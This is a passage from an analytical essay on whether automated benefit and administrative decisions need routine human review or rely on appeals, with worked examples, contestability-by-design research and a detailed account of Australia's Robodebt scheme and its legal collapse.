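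The formula treats the two arrangements as alternatives, but many claimants can appeal even after an official has reviewed their case. In the example, routine review leaves 7,000 errors. If the people affected appealed and won at the same rates, they would get another 560 corrected, for a total of 3,560. Without routine review, appeals would correct only 800 errors, and appeal take-up would have to reach 44.5% to match that total. The formula also gives the same weight to an error corrected before the money stops as to one corrected months later.

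The agency could spend the time it saved on making appeals work better. If a routine check takes three minutes and an appeal takes an hour, the 100,000 checks take 5,000 hours and the 2,800 appeals take 2,800. The difference of 2,200 hours is enough for 13,200 ten-minute phone calls to people whose payments had stopped. If the agency chose whom to call at random, it would reach about 1,320 of the 10,000 wronged claimants. Even if all of them appealed, and ignoring the time those appeals would take, the calls would add only about 950 corrected errors. A clearer letter to all 100,000 people might achieve more, because it would raise the appeal rate among all wronged claimants and take hardly any staff time.

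## The case for keeping routine review

People who want to keep routine review care mostly about who has to correct errors and how much damage happens first, and a count of corrected errors measures neither. These people can accept that officials miss many errors and still hold that somebody should look at Anna's case before the agency stops her allowance.

### Checking the facts before acting

Defenders of routine review argue that whoever uses power over a person should first establish that the facts justify it. The agency chose to compare its list with airline records, so it should find out whether Anna lives in the country, rather than leave her to establish this through an appeal.

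The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, a 2026 opinion piece by the entrepreneur Reuben Steiger, makes this argument from US constitutional law. Before the state takes someone's liberty or property, it owes them a reason, a chance to respond and a human who has to listen. Steiger complains that automated systems "flip the burden", so that claimants must disprove the machine's verdict, as happened to benefit recipients under Australia's Robodebt scheme. He also points out that the US already has a rule for cases like Anna's, the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, which bars agencies from stopping anyone's benefits because of a computer match until they have verified the match and let the person respond. Under that Act, Anna's agency would have had to look for other evidence and write to her before it stopped the money.

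The principle seems right, but it doesn't justify routine human review. A program could search the payroll records, find Anna's wages and drop her from the list without an official opening her file. Agencies need people for this only when the evidence requires judgement, as when HMRC's staff had to tell a job from a pension. A letter asking Anna for her side before the cut would also help to establish the facts, if she answers it.

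### A right that people have to claim

The UK's old bar on automated decisions protected Anna even if she had never heard of it. The new safeguards depend largely on her using them, so they mainly protect people who are able to do so. While the reform was before Parliament, the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group objected in its *Letter to Peter Kyle*, the technology secretary, to "requiring individuals to scrutinise, contest and assert their rights" against decisions made by AI.

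Open Rights Group's *ADM joint letter* (2024) cited the school-leaving grades that an algorithm assigned to English pupils in 2020 and a set of Uber dismissals that drivers successfully challenged in the Netherlands. The letter claimed that people could not challenge a decision like the grading under the new rules. That looks overstated, at least for the Act as Parliament passed it, because Article 22C lets people contest significant automated decisions. The Uber example also supports the case for appeals. The drivers won because they brought a challenge, so even a bar on automated decisions may need somebody to enforce it.

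In *AI and the Public Sector*, a policy paper for Open Rights Group, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026) argues that saving officials work can create work for the public. People have to recognise a problem, establish it and persuade an official to act, and even if they win, they cannot get back the time and money they spent. He includes appeals among the "superficial mechanisms" that reform proposals sometimes rely on. He accepts that rules requiring individuals to act can be part of the answer, but not the only or main part. Liberal Democrat, Labour and Green MPs wrote forewords to the paper, and Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat, repeats that the burden must not fall on individual members of the public.

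Similarly, the GDPR's preamble says that the automated decisions the exceptions allow "should not concern a child", and a child is badly placed to demand a review.

Many governments have endorsed some right to a human decision, but mostly in forms that people have to claim. *The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among the supporters. It distinguishes three versions of the right:

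- People may contest a machine's decision before a human reviewer, which is an appeal on request.
- People may opt out and have a human decide instead. They must still ask, and they need to know beforehand that a machine is going to decide.
- The law may exclude machines from certain kinds of decision altogether.

Only excluding machines from the decision protects someone who does nothing. This goes further than routine review, because a human makes the decision instead of checking it. The long list of supporters is therefore weak evidence that governments want an official to check every case.

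Some people with a good case never appeal, though it is unclear how many. But routine review also misses some people. The official who searched the payroll records would have found nothing if Anna had been self-employed, so his check works best for people who are well documented. People missing from the records may often be the same people who struggle with an appeal. They also depend on the agency to carry out the check properly. The Contrarian article complains that US protections take effect only when someone sues, and that the people these systems hit hardest are the least able to sue. A duty of routine review has the same problem, because Anna would have no way of knowing if the agency skipped the check.

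### Harm that a reversal cannot repair

An appeal can reverse a decision without undoing the harm it caused. The Contrarian article describes how Indiana's automated system cut off benefits to Omega Young, a cancer patient, because she had missed a recertification appointment while she was in hospital. She won her appeal the day after she died, and statistics on appeals would count her case as a success. A routine check might have saved her benefits, but only if the official had found out where she was, for example by phoning her.

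The comparison between routine review and appeals can take this into account. Let s be the share of the harm that a successful appeal repairs. Officials who catch an error before the decision takes effect prevent all of the harm, so appeals do as well as routine review only if

a × r × s ≥ h

where, as before, a is take-up, r is the success rate of justified appeals and h is the share of errors that routine review catches. The table gives the take-up that appeals would need when r is 80%. The figures are invented.

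| Share of harm that a successful appeal repairs | Take-up needed if officials catch 30% of errors | Take-up needed if officials catch 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 37.5% | 6.25% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% |
| 25% | Impossible | 25% |
| 5% | Impossible | Impossible |

If the agency repays Anna's arrears within a few weeks, the appeal repairs most of the harm. If she has lost her flat in the meantime, the appeal may repair half of it or less. After a wrongful deportation to a dangerous country, an appeal could repair almost none of the harm. In that case, routine review would prevent more harm than the best appeals process, even if officials caught only one error in twenty.

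This is the strongest argument for routine review because it holds even if the review is poor. It assumes that a poor check makes nothing else worse, but Green warns that human oversight gives agencies a false sense of security. Suppose officials catch 5% of errors and the agency, trusting them, buys a cheaper program that makes 10,600 errors instead of 10,000. Officials then catch 530 and let 10,070 through, 70 more than if the agency had kept the better program and checked nothing. A weak check on irreversible decisions is therefore worth having only if the agency tests and runs the program as carefully as it would without the check.

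An agency could also delay carrying out a decision until the person has had time to appeal. That would protect Anna's flat if she objects, but not if the letter never reaches her.

### People who cannot be told

Some people can't contest a decision because telling them about it would defeat its purpose. In *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18), a 2020 ruling on French surveillance law, the EU's Court of Justice considered the automated analysis of phone and internet traffic and location data. The court held that because such analysis always has some margin of error, somebody must re-examine each positive result individually, "by non-automated means", before the authorities take a measure that adversely affects the person, such as collecting their data in real time (paragraph 182). The authorities may not base such a measure "solely and decisively" on the automated result.

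The only reason given in the paragraph is the margin of error. That reason alone would also cover Anna, since flight records produce false matches too. But the GDPR's exceptions allow automated decisions even though computers make mistakes, so the ruling probably doesn't reach that far. Unlike with a benefit cut, the target of surveillance doesn't know about it, and the state can't forget what it has learned.

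Surveillance is also a setting where an official's check is more likely to work. Suppose an automated analysis covers a million people, 100 of whom are real suspects, and flags 99 of the suspects and 1% of everyone else. About 10,000 of the roughly 10,100 people flagged would be innocent. An official who approved every flag would be wrong about 99% of the time, compared with 10% in the benefits example, and would soon have a reason to examine the flags more carefully.

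The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* also requires human review when police and other law enforcement bodies cannot tell someone about an automated decision (section 50C(3)). These bodies must normally offer the same four safeguards as other organisations, but they can withhold all four where necessary, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation or to protect national security. They must then reconsider the decision "as soon as reasonably practicable", with meaningful human involvement. For example, if a police program picks out a traveller for searches at the border, and a warning would let him change his route, an officer has to reconsider the case without being asked.

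In the Act, Parliament made the affected person responsible for starting a review, but required a human review without a request where the person can't start one. This is evidence of what legislators thought a fair procedure needs, but not of how many errors such reviews find. The unrequested review is also weaker than what the EU court required, because the decision can take effect first. The body reconsiders its own decision, no outsider has to see the result, and the traveller would never learn that the review had not taken place.

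The Act does not apply the idea consistently either. For the intelligence services, a decision is not entirely automated if the process includes "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". It seems to be enough that an official could have reviewed the decision, even if none did. Yet people whom an intelligence service is watching are among the least likely to find out about such a decision.

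Defenders of routine review can extend the argument to benefits. If Anna's letter goes to an old address, she is as unable to contest the cut as the traveller is to contest the search, yet the law guarantees a second look only to him. The agency could answer that it tried to tell her, whereas the police chose not to tell him. That answer is fair unless the agency has reason to suspect a problem, as when the post office returns the letter or the agency's own records show that the claimant is in a coma. An agency can identify such cases with little effort and send them to an official.

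The usual ways of improving appeals, such as clearer letters or free advice, don't help people who don't know that a decision has been made. The argument for routine review still holds in these cases, though they are probably a small share of automated decisions.

### Which decisions would still need an official

Campaigners who object to appeals do not always demand routine review. When the government published the Bill, Open Rights Group's *Data Use and Access Bill will fail to protect public from AI* warned that life-changing decisions in policing, welfare and immigration "could be made without human review". But in the organisation's August 2026 paper, Mackenzie-Gray Scott makes eight recommendations, including impact assessments before an agency uses a system, regular audits, approvals that expire and an independent regulator. None would require an official to check every decision.

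He has doubts about such checks himself. He sorts public tasks by how much they vary and by whether an error could interfere with human rights. He considers AI suitable for standardised tasks where errors rarely affect rights and can ordinarily be reversed, and unjustifiable for varied tasks where errors could violate rights. He thinks standardised tasks with serious consequences may be the hardest case, and deciding who gets a child allowance would presumably be one of them. He expects automation bias to grow as a system proves reliable at such a task. If agencies use AI at all, he would often prefer a person to make the decision with the machine's help.

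He also warns that checking a machine's work can take longer than doing the work without it. That depends on the task. Officials could hardly check 200,000 families against airline records by hand, but they can check the payroll records of the few thousand a program flags.

A narrower defence would keep routine review only for decisions that a later reversal cannot repair or that the person cannot contest. Even critics of a general right to a human decision leave room for this. The abstract of *The Right to a Human Decision* objects to relying on humans in the loop "alone" and calls for additional or alternative mechanisms. The EU's Platform Work Directive already takes this approach for platform workers. Article 10(5) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform can lift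 a suspension in seconds, so the EU's legislators evidently considered the lost income as well as whether the decision was formally reversible.

Limiting routine review to decisions that could do lasting harm would also give officials more time for each case, which could make the checks better. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the earlier example were of that kind, officials could spend an hour on each with the 5,000 hours that the routine checks took. That is long enough to phone Anna and ask how she got home.

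It is hard to decide in advance which cases belong among the 5,000. Losing one month's allowance may inconvenience one family and lead to eviction for another, and the program that proposes the cut may have no information about their rent. An agency could use rough signs, such as whether the allowance is most of the household's income, but it would save money by drawing the category narrowly. It could also claim to have reviewed cases it had barely looked at. *The right to human decision* points out that the line between a human decision and an AI decision is not always clear and that joint decisions by people and machines will blur it further. An official who spends the hour reading a summary by the same program that proposed the cut might satisfy the rule without learning anything about Anna.

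## The view that appeals work only in systems built to be contested

An official who sees only the program's summary of Anna's case will probably miss the mistake, whether he reads it before the cut or after she objects. Supporters of contestability by design therefore care less about when a human looks at a case than about how the organisation built the system, such as whether it keeps the evidence behind each decision. Adding a complaint form at the end does little if nobody can find out why the program decided as it did.

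### What the theory asks at each stage

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, identifies two weaknesses in the GDPR's right to human intervention. It is unclear whether the right covers decisions that a program only influences. It may also fail in practice, because people lack the information to use it or because the human who steps in has their own biases. Almada concludes that organisations have to treat the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life. According to Lyons and colleagues, he also wants a representative group of those affected to take part in the design, which should reveal risks before the system decides anything. For example, a parent from Newry, near the Irish border, could have warned HMRC during the design that some travellers come home through the Republic.

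Other work concerns tools for professionals. Hirsch and colleagues, whose work Lyons and colleagues summarise, designed software that evaluates how psychotherapists treat their patients, so its expert users are also the people it judges. They recommend testing the model to make it more accurate, showing how it reached each result and how certain that result is, training users and monitoring the system for recurring faults. Mulligan, Kluttz and Kohli likewise want experts to question and correct a system's reasoning, partly so that the experts feel responsible for the outcome.

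*Designing for Contestation* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2019) distinguishes such tools from procedures that let affected people appeal, which need not involve using the software. The distinction matters because a tool that lets an official question a data match improves routine review at least as much as it improves appeals.

The design researcher Kars Alfrink and his colleagues combined many of these proposals in a framework. According to its one-page summary, *Contestable AI by Design*, developers build in safeguards that limit what both staff and software can do, and staff can correct or override the system. Affected people get explanations and can ask for human intervention. Outside groups can examine the system and intervene on other people's behalf. The table shows roughly what the proposals in this literature would require in Anna's case.

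| Stage | Requirement | In Anna's case |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Consult the people affected, including on whether to automate | Someone asks about journeys home by land |
| Data | Keep a record of what the program used, so that others can trace the result | The agency can show which flight record stopped the allowance |
| Notice | Tell people about the decision, the reasons and the way to contest it | The letter mentions the missing return flight |
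| Review | Hear the person and be able to change the result | An official weighs the bus ticket |
| Feedback | Use successful challenges to correct the system | The agency stops relying on flight records near the border |

Landau and colleagues value challenges partly because they can reveal systemic errors, but feedback can also make a system worse. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (December 2025) warns that when software learns from users' corrections, the users' biases may worsen those already in the data. Appeals carry a similar risk if the agency retrains its program on past cuts and counts every unanswered letter as a correct decision, because the program will learn to cut off the kind of people who don't answer letters.

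### What it means to contest a decision

*From Stem to Stern* (2024) describes a field split between legal scholars, who work on a right to contest, and human-computer interaction researchers, who work on design. One of the legal scholars, Sarra (2020), points out in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that the GDPR lists contesting a decision separately from obtaining human intervention and expressing a view, and infers that it must mean more than either. The term goes back to the *litis contestatio* of Roman law, the point when the parties called witnesses and fixed what the judge had to decide. In Sarra's reading, people who contest a decision are entitled to a hearing, to bring evidence and to receive a judgment from somebody equally distant from both sides. On that reading, an official who rechecks Anna's file without speaking to her has intervened but has not dealt with her challenge.

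Sarra also found a loophole in Article 22, which covers only decisions made solely by computer. A company could instruct an employee to confirm every decision, then argue that a human made them and customers can no longer contest them. Sarra proposes that the right to contest should lapse only if the employee changes the decision. A company might also let a second program settle disputes about the first, and a third settle disputes about the second, until the customer explicitly asked for a human. He doubts that this is legitimate, because a dispute is about one person's situation and statistics about other people cannot settle it.

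His demand for a judge equally distant from both sides is hard to meet inside an organisation. He wants companies to set up procedures that are faster and less formal than a court but protect people just as well, yet the company would normally employ the reviewer. For decisions authorised by law, such as Anna's, he relies on the existing courts and expects legislators to add stronger safeguards. Anna would get an independent judge only if she pursued her case as far as court.

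In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions in addition to the regulation of whole systems. They classify contestation procedures along two axes. The first is whether the law sets details such as notice and deadlines in advance (a contestation rule) or grants the right and leaves the details to others (a contestation standard). The second is whether the law regulates only the procedure or also adds substantive grounds on which a person may win. The table gives an invented version of Anna's right for each of the four types.

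| | Procedure only | Procedure and substantive grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | The agency must answer an objection within 30 days | The agency must answer within 30 days and restore the allowance if she proves she lived in the country |
| Standard | Anna may contest the decision | Anna may contest the decision if it is inaccurate or unfair |

The UK's Article 22C is close to a procedural standard, and the ICO's draft time limit would make it more like a rule. A standard can fit very different kinds of decision, but it lets the organisation whose decision Anna is contesting design the process for contesting it.

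### Four things a person might object to

When the Australian government proposed that people should be able to challenge the "use or output" of an algorithm, many of the 65 submissions studied by Lyons and colleagues asked that people also be able to challenge the training data, the decision rules, the role of staff and the effects on whole groups. These requests came mostly from institutions, since 29 of the submissions were from companies and industry bodies and only four from community organisations. Together, the submissions and the legal literature suggest four things people could contest: an input, the rule applied, the use of automation at all, and the system as a whole.

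Anna's own objection is to an input, a fact that the agency has wrong. Once the agency has corrected the fact, it can apply the same rule again. This takes little special design beyond a letter that mentions the fact and an official who reads the reply.

Now suppose that Anna really was abroad for thirteen weeks to look after her dying mother, and that the law allows longer absences for this reason but the program only counts weeks. Every fact in her file is correct, so she has to object to the program's rule. She needs a reviewer who compares the decision with the law instead of checking the program's count. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* makes the same point about a disability benefit that depends on "medical necessity". It argues that claimants must be able to prove necessity using factors the program doesn't consider.

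Objecting to a rule is much harder when the rule is secret. Lyons and colleagues describe how Houston's school district used a statistical model to evaluate teachers and, in some cases, to end their contracts. The company behind the model treated its methods as a trade secret. Twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that they had no meaningful way to challenge the results.

Anna might also accept the facts and the rule but object to the use of automation, because she thinks a person should decide whether somebody has left the country. Sarra says that people cannot use the right to contest just to complain about automation, since it applies where the law already permits automation. But he also thinks a dispute can extend to an organisation's basic choices, including why it used a system that is hard to explain. An appeal is a late stage to raise this objection, because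 a reviewer who agrees with Anna can do little more than decide her case by hand. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* suggests looking at procurement, when a public body decides whether it needs a system, but it is unclear whether outsiders can challenge that decision.

Finally, Anna might object to the system as a whole because it keeps misjudging people who live near a border. Her appeal is a poor way to show this, since the reviewer sees only her file. Lyons and colleagues explain that in Australian administrative law, individuals can appeal, while an ombudsman investigates faults that may not show up in any single case. They suggest that audits could investigate such faults in algorithms.

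Contestable design therefore seems to matter most when someone objects to a rule. Ordinary appeals can correct factual errors, and even well-designed appeals are badly suited to deciding whether an agency should automate or whether its system treats a whole group unfairly.

### Does "contestable" mean anything definite?

One objection to the theory is that "contestable" has come to mean everything people want from a system. Even practitioners use the word loosely. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (2021) draws on interviews with designers and developers, and reports that contestability was "also understood as interpretability". Alfrink's framework includes quality assurance and risk mitigation, which a careful organisation would want even if nobody could object to its decisions. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* adds the option of rejecting AI altogether and an organisational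 culture that supports challenges.

Some of the theory's supporters define its core more narrowly. Almada's bare minimum, which Lyons and colleagues quote, is that users and third parties can effectively seek human intervention in a decision. Sarra's minimum is a hearing, evidence and an impartial judgment. One way to limit the term is to count only features without which a person with a good case would be less likely to win. Records of the data and rules behind each decision would count, but testing the model for accuracy before launch generally wouldn't, though it is valuable.

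A more serious problem is that little evidence supports the theory's central claim. *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023) concedes that nobody had validated Alfrink's framework and that it lacked guidance for practitioners. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* calls the lack of observations from systems in use a blind spot. Thousands of HMRC claimants got their payments back even though the scheme was poorly designed for people with a good case. This suggests that appeals can work in systems that weren't built to be contested, at least for errors of fact.

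The best recent evidence concerns whether people feel fairly treated. In a crowdsourced experiment for her doctoral thesis at Delft, *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) found that explanations and the chance to appeal made a process seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. In a further study, she found a positive effect of human intervention and, based on the results, advised against limiting that intervention to the final decision.

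This is mildly encouraging for appeals, but an organisation could also score well by hearing people out without ever changing a decision. Her interviews about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals are perhaps more useful to an agency. They showed that people's ability to contest a decision depends on their dealings with officials and third parties, so a well-designed web form may not be enough.

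### Who pays?

Sarra accepts that his version of the right is demanding, but argues that the organisation already profits greatly from automation. That argument works for a tax authority or a large bank. But Adobe warned in its submission to the Australian government that having to review decisions internally could burden small businesses.

Size matters, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a contestable system costs 200,000 euros a year more to build and maintain than an ordinary one, and an hour of staff time costs 40 euros. An agency that makes 100,000 adverse decisions a year would pay the same 200,000 euros for a three-minute check of each. If the number of decisions doubled, the checks would cost twice as much, while the extra cost of the contestable system would hardly change. But a lender that refuses 500 loans a year could check every refusal for 1,000 euros, so small organisations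 would do better to have somebody look at each case.

A small lender could instead buy a contestable system from a supplier that spreads the cost over many customers. But buyers often lack the expertise to examine these systems, and suppliers may withhold information as commercially confidential. The lender might then be able to reverse a refusal but not correct the model that caused it.

### When the stakes are high

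Supporters of the theory have ways to avoid returning to routine review when a mistake would be serious. Lyons and colleagues want a fuller procedure where a decision affects someone's rights, and they cite the Australian practice of warning people about a likely adverse decision so that they can respond first. In Anna's case, an official would read her reply before the money stopped, but he still wouldn't open the files of people who did not reply. Almada has suggested that a trusted outside program could recheck decisions automatically. An agency could then send officials only the cases in which the outside program disagrees with its own, which would have helped Anna if the outside program had searched the payroll records.

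Neither of these protects someone who cannot respond and whose case both programs get wrong. There is therefore still a case for routine review of irreversible decisions, unless the agency doesn't automate them. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* notes that if people cannot contest a system's results effectively, its designers are unlikely to consider abandoning the project, since they would see that as a failure. Abandoning it may be the best outcome for the people affected, though.

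Lyons and colleagues call contestation the last line of defence and want organisations to design lawful systems in consultation with the people affected. They also cite the AI Now Institute, a US research group, which found that governments have pointed to existing appeals "to resist oversight and reform".

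## The Robodebt scheme and the burden of proof

Australia already had an independent tribunal for welfare appeals when its government stopped having officers check suspected overpayments one by one. The replacement, known as Robodebt, calculated debts by computer and left people to object. It began with pilots in 2015 and continued in several versions until the government abandoned the method in November 2019. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports 794,000 legally unfounded debts against 526,000 people. Carney, a law professor, is not a neutral observer, since he ruled against the scheme as a member of the tribunal, but the figures come from a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that reported in 2023. Robodebt is probably the largest test so far of replacing an official's check with a chance to object.

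### From an officer's enquiry to an automatic letter

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, had for years compared the income people declared to it with tax office records. According to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), officers at the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, used to pick out about 20,000 files a year with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, required the employer to supply more exact pay records. The department might raise a debt only after these steps. Most discrepancies never reached an officer, but the department normally didn't raise a debt on the basis of a data match alone.

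In 2015 the government decided to pursue the rest. It planned 866,857 reviews covering three financial years and expected them to save A$1.1 billion before costs. Officers working at the old pace would have needed about 43 years, so the savings depended on handling nearly every case online, with minimal work by the department's staff. After a limited release in July 2016, the department launched the full system in September and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week, the same as the number of files its officers used to examine in a year.

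Under the new system, a program compared the income that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared. If the two differed, the department wrote to ask the person for an explanation online. If none came, or if the explanation didn't resolve the discrepancy, the program recalculated the benefit as though the person had earned the employer's figure in equal amounts each fortnight over the period the employer had named. The department then claimed back the difference plus a 10% "recovery fee". It deducted the money from current benefits, or sent debt collectors after former recipients who didn't respond. It could also seize their tax refunds.

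The program did the same to people who went online and confirmed the employer's figure. Many confirmed it because it was correct as a total for the year. Nobody warned them that the program would then spread it over the whole period.

### How averaging creates a debt

An invented example with simplified benefit rules shows the fault. Ben, a kitchen hand, earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, from July to December, and draws no benefit. Then the restaurant lets him go, and for the next 13 fortnights he earns nothing and draws a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200 a fortnight. Ben has no income while he draws the benefit, so he is entitled to the full A$600 and owes nothing.

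The restaurant reports to the tax office that it paid Ben A$26,000 in the financial year, which runs from July to June. Spread over 26 fortnights, that comes to A$1,000 in each. At that income his benefit would be

600 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 200) = A$200

so the program concludes that Centrelink overpaid him by A$400 in each of the 13 fortnights when he was out of work. That makes a debt of A$5,200, and the recovery fee raises it to A$5,720.

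Every figure the program started with was correct. Ben earned A$26,000, and he was right to declare no income while he was on benefit. If the restaurant had reported the dates of his job, the program would have divided the A$26,000 over the 13 fortnights he worked and found no income in the months when he drew benefit. But employers only had to report income for the financial year as a whole, so Ben was given a debt because the restaurant left out the dates.

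Averaging does no harm to someone who earns the same wage all year, but people often draw benefits because their work is irregular. According to Carney, the government's own data already contradicted the idea that recipients had continuous and stable incomes. The Social Security Act 1991 bases entitlement on what a person earned in each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they have no work. In late 2014, before the government approved the scheme, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging.

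### Who had to prove what

The burden of proof determines who must produce evidence and who loses if nobody does. Before Robodebt, the department carried both parts of this burden, because its officers had to find out what people had earned and could not normally raise a debt until they had done so. Robodebt shifted both parts to the recipient.

Ben was much worse placed than the department to carry the burden of proof. The department could legally require employers to hand over pay information, whereas Ben could only ask. Some people's former employers had closed or were unhelpful. Other people had left on bad terms, or did not want an old boss to learn that they had been on benefits. The debts could go back about five years, but the department's website, at least at first, advised people to keep payslips for six months. The department also deliberately left its compliance division's phone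 number out of the letters so that people would have to respond online.

Asking for a review didn't necessarily help. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* refers to evidence that Centrelink refused to review debts unless people supplied payslips or bank statements. Ben could therefore reach an official and still lose because he lacked the documents he had been unable to upload.

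Asking the person first has some merit. Anna, whose child allowance stopped because of a missing flight record, was the only one who had the bus ticket, and she had travelled only a few months earlier. But the agency can get payroll records more easily than the person can, and few people could say what they earned in a particular fortnight four years ago.

In legal terms, Robodebt worked as a presumption, meaning that the department treated an inference as true until someone disproved it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the department as inviting people to "rebut the inference" that they had under-reported their income. Presumptions are common in law and reasonable when the inference is usually right. But an annual total is almost no evidence of what a casual worker earned in one fortnight. Carney argues that the department had no probative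 evidence, meaning evidence that tends to prove the debt. On this view, Ben had nothing to rebut, and the department should have lost even if he never replied.

To charge the recovery fee, the department also needed grounds for believing that Ben had broken the law by failing to report a change in income. It treated the average as proof of that too.

### People who did not answer

In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. The department launched the online system without properly evaluating these pilots. By 27 January 2017 it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those subject to the online system. Averaging had become the normal outcome, though the figure includes people who confirmed their annual income, so it doesn't measure how many never responded.

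Some people could not have answered the department's first letter because it went to the last address on file, which might be years old. Parliament of Australia's *Communicating with Centrelink*, a chapter of a Senate committee's report, puts the number who missed the letter for this reason at around 5,000. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents community welfare organisations, estimated that more than 6,500 people heard about their debt from a debt collector instead of from Centrelink. The department later switched to registered post.

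Officials told the committee that they had underestimated how many people would not respond, and blamed much of the trouble on people who didn't engage with them. But their own evidence shows that a failure to respond is weak evidence that someone owes money. In another payment area, apparently unconnected with Robodebt, the department sent about 300,000 reminders, and 65,000 people received a debt because they hadn't updated their details. About 21,000 of them later had the debt reduced to zero. The department's witness explained that they "had done everything; they just had not told us". Nearly a third of those who received a debt therefore owed nothing, and the true share may be higher, since some of the other 44,000 may never have explained themselves.

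The refunds cannot be used to calculate the same share for Robodebt. In 2020 the government promised to cancel every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion. The Royal Commission accepted that some of these people had been overpaid, but the department had never collected the evidence needed to distinguish them from people like Ben.

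The scheme also failed to save staff time as intended. The website failed so badly that the department had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to deal with enquiries, and it became clear that the scheme would never produce the promised savings. The demands were so often wrong or incomprehensible that they created a new queue, whereas relying on objections is meant to free officials for the cases that need them.

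### Appeals that succeeded and changed nothing

People with a Robodebt could ask the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body, to look at the decision afresh. At the tribunal's first tier, a member heard the applicant in private, normally with nobody from the department present, and the tribunal did not publish the result. Either side could then take the case to a second tier, where both had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

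Carney heard one of the first-tier cases in March 2017. He required the department to make submissions on particular questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, left two of the questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful. He set the debt aside because averaged tax data could neither prove an overpayment nor create a debt in law. The department concluded that it had no grounds to challenge his decision.

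The judge Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-tier decisions between 2016 and 2022 that questioned the legal basis for averaging, and around 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Bill Shorten, then the minister for government services, gave Parliament a slightly lower figure of 424, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. On either count, nearly four out of five of these decisions questioned averaging, but there were fewer than 550 of them, less than one for every 1,400 debts. This isn't the take-up rate, because other people may have succeeded in an internal review or on other grounds, but very few Robodebts came before an outsider who examined the method.

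When the tribunal ruled against it, the department obtained other evidence about that applicant's income, as directed, but ignored the tribunal's reasoning and went on averaging everyone else's income. Its arrangements with the Department of Social Services required it to refer decisions that raised significant errors of law, so that the government could either appeal or change course. Instead, Kyrou explains, it felt free to reject that reasoning because not every member had rejected averaging. The 114 decisions in its favour therefore helped it justify continuing the practice.

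Applicants who had won had no reason to appeal, so only the department could take the 431 cases to the second tier, where a loss would be published. In May 2018 it received a recommendation not to challenge one ruling because that would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Applicants and their advisers could not look up the unpublished decisions. Under the government's duty to litigate fairly, the department should have told the tribunal about Carney's ruling in later cases, but it did not. Even its own reviewers may not have known about such rulings. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a tribunal finding that the debts were legally unenforceable.

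The economic case for appeals relies partly on deterrence. In Shavell's model, officials stay close to the correct decision because reversal leaves them worse off. In Australia, a first-tier reversal lost the department one debt, whereas a published defeat could have ended the whole scheme, so it was rational for the department to lose hundreds of cases quietly.

### How the scheme ended

In mid-2018 a tribunal decision that relied on one of Carney's articles led the Department of Social Services to ask the law firm Clayton Utz for advice. In a draft delivered that August, the firm concluded that the law did not permit averaging. Nobody acted on the draft or had it finalised.

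Two Federal Court cases in 2019 finally forced the government to act. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised that averaging could not prove a debt because the applicant's income had varied. Rather than defend its method and obtain a ruling, the department recalculated her debt to nil on other evidence, hoping that this would end the case. Its lawyers also suggested consulting the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averages could not establish a debt without evidence that the person had earned a steady fortnightly income over exactly the periods the employer had reported. The government then settled the second case, *Amato*. In November 2019 the court declared, as part of the settlement, that averaged tax data could not satisfy a decision-maker that a debt existed. The refunds followed in 2020, after people affected had brought a class action.

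The Royal Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and criticised the department for not investigating discrepancies before it demanded explanations. One might expect it to have recommended bringing the officers back. But the list of 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) includes none that would require an official to approve every automated decision. The closest is that staff should take each person's circumstances into account before they start to recover a debt. For automated decisions in general, the commission recommended:

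- a clear path to a review for the people affected
- plain-language explanations on departments' websites of how the process works
- access to the business rules and algorithms, so that independent experts can examine them
- a body with the power to monitor and audit such systems.

It also wanted the tribunal to publish important first-tier decisions on social security, and the departments to bring them to senior officials' attention. These proposals keep the right to review but also open the system to people other than the applicant.

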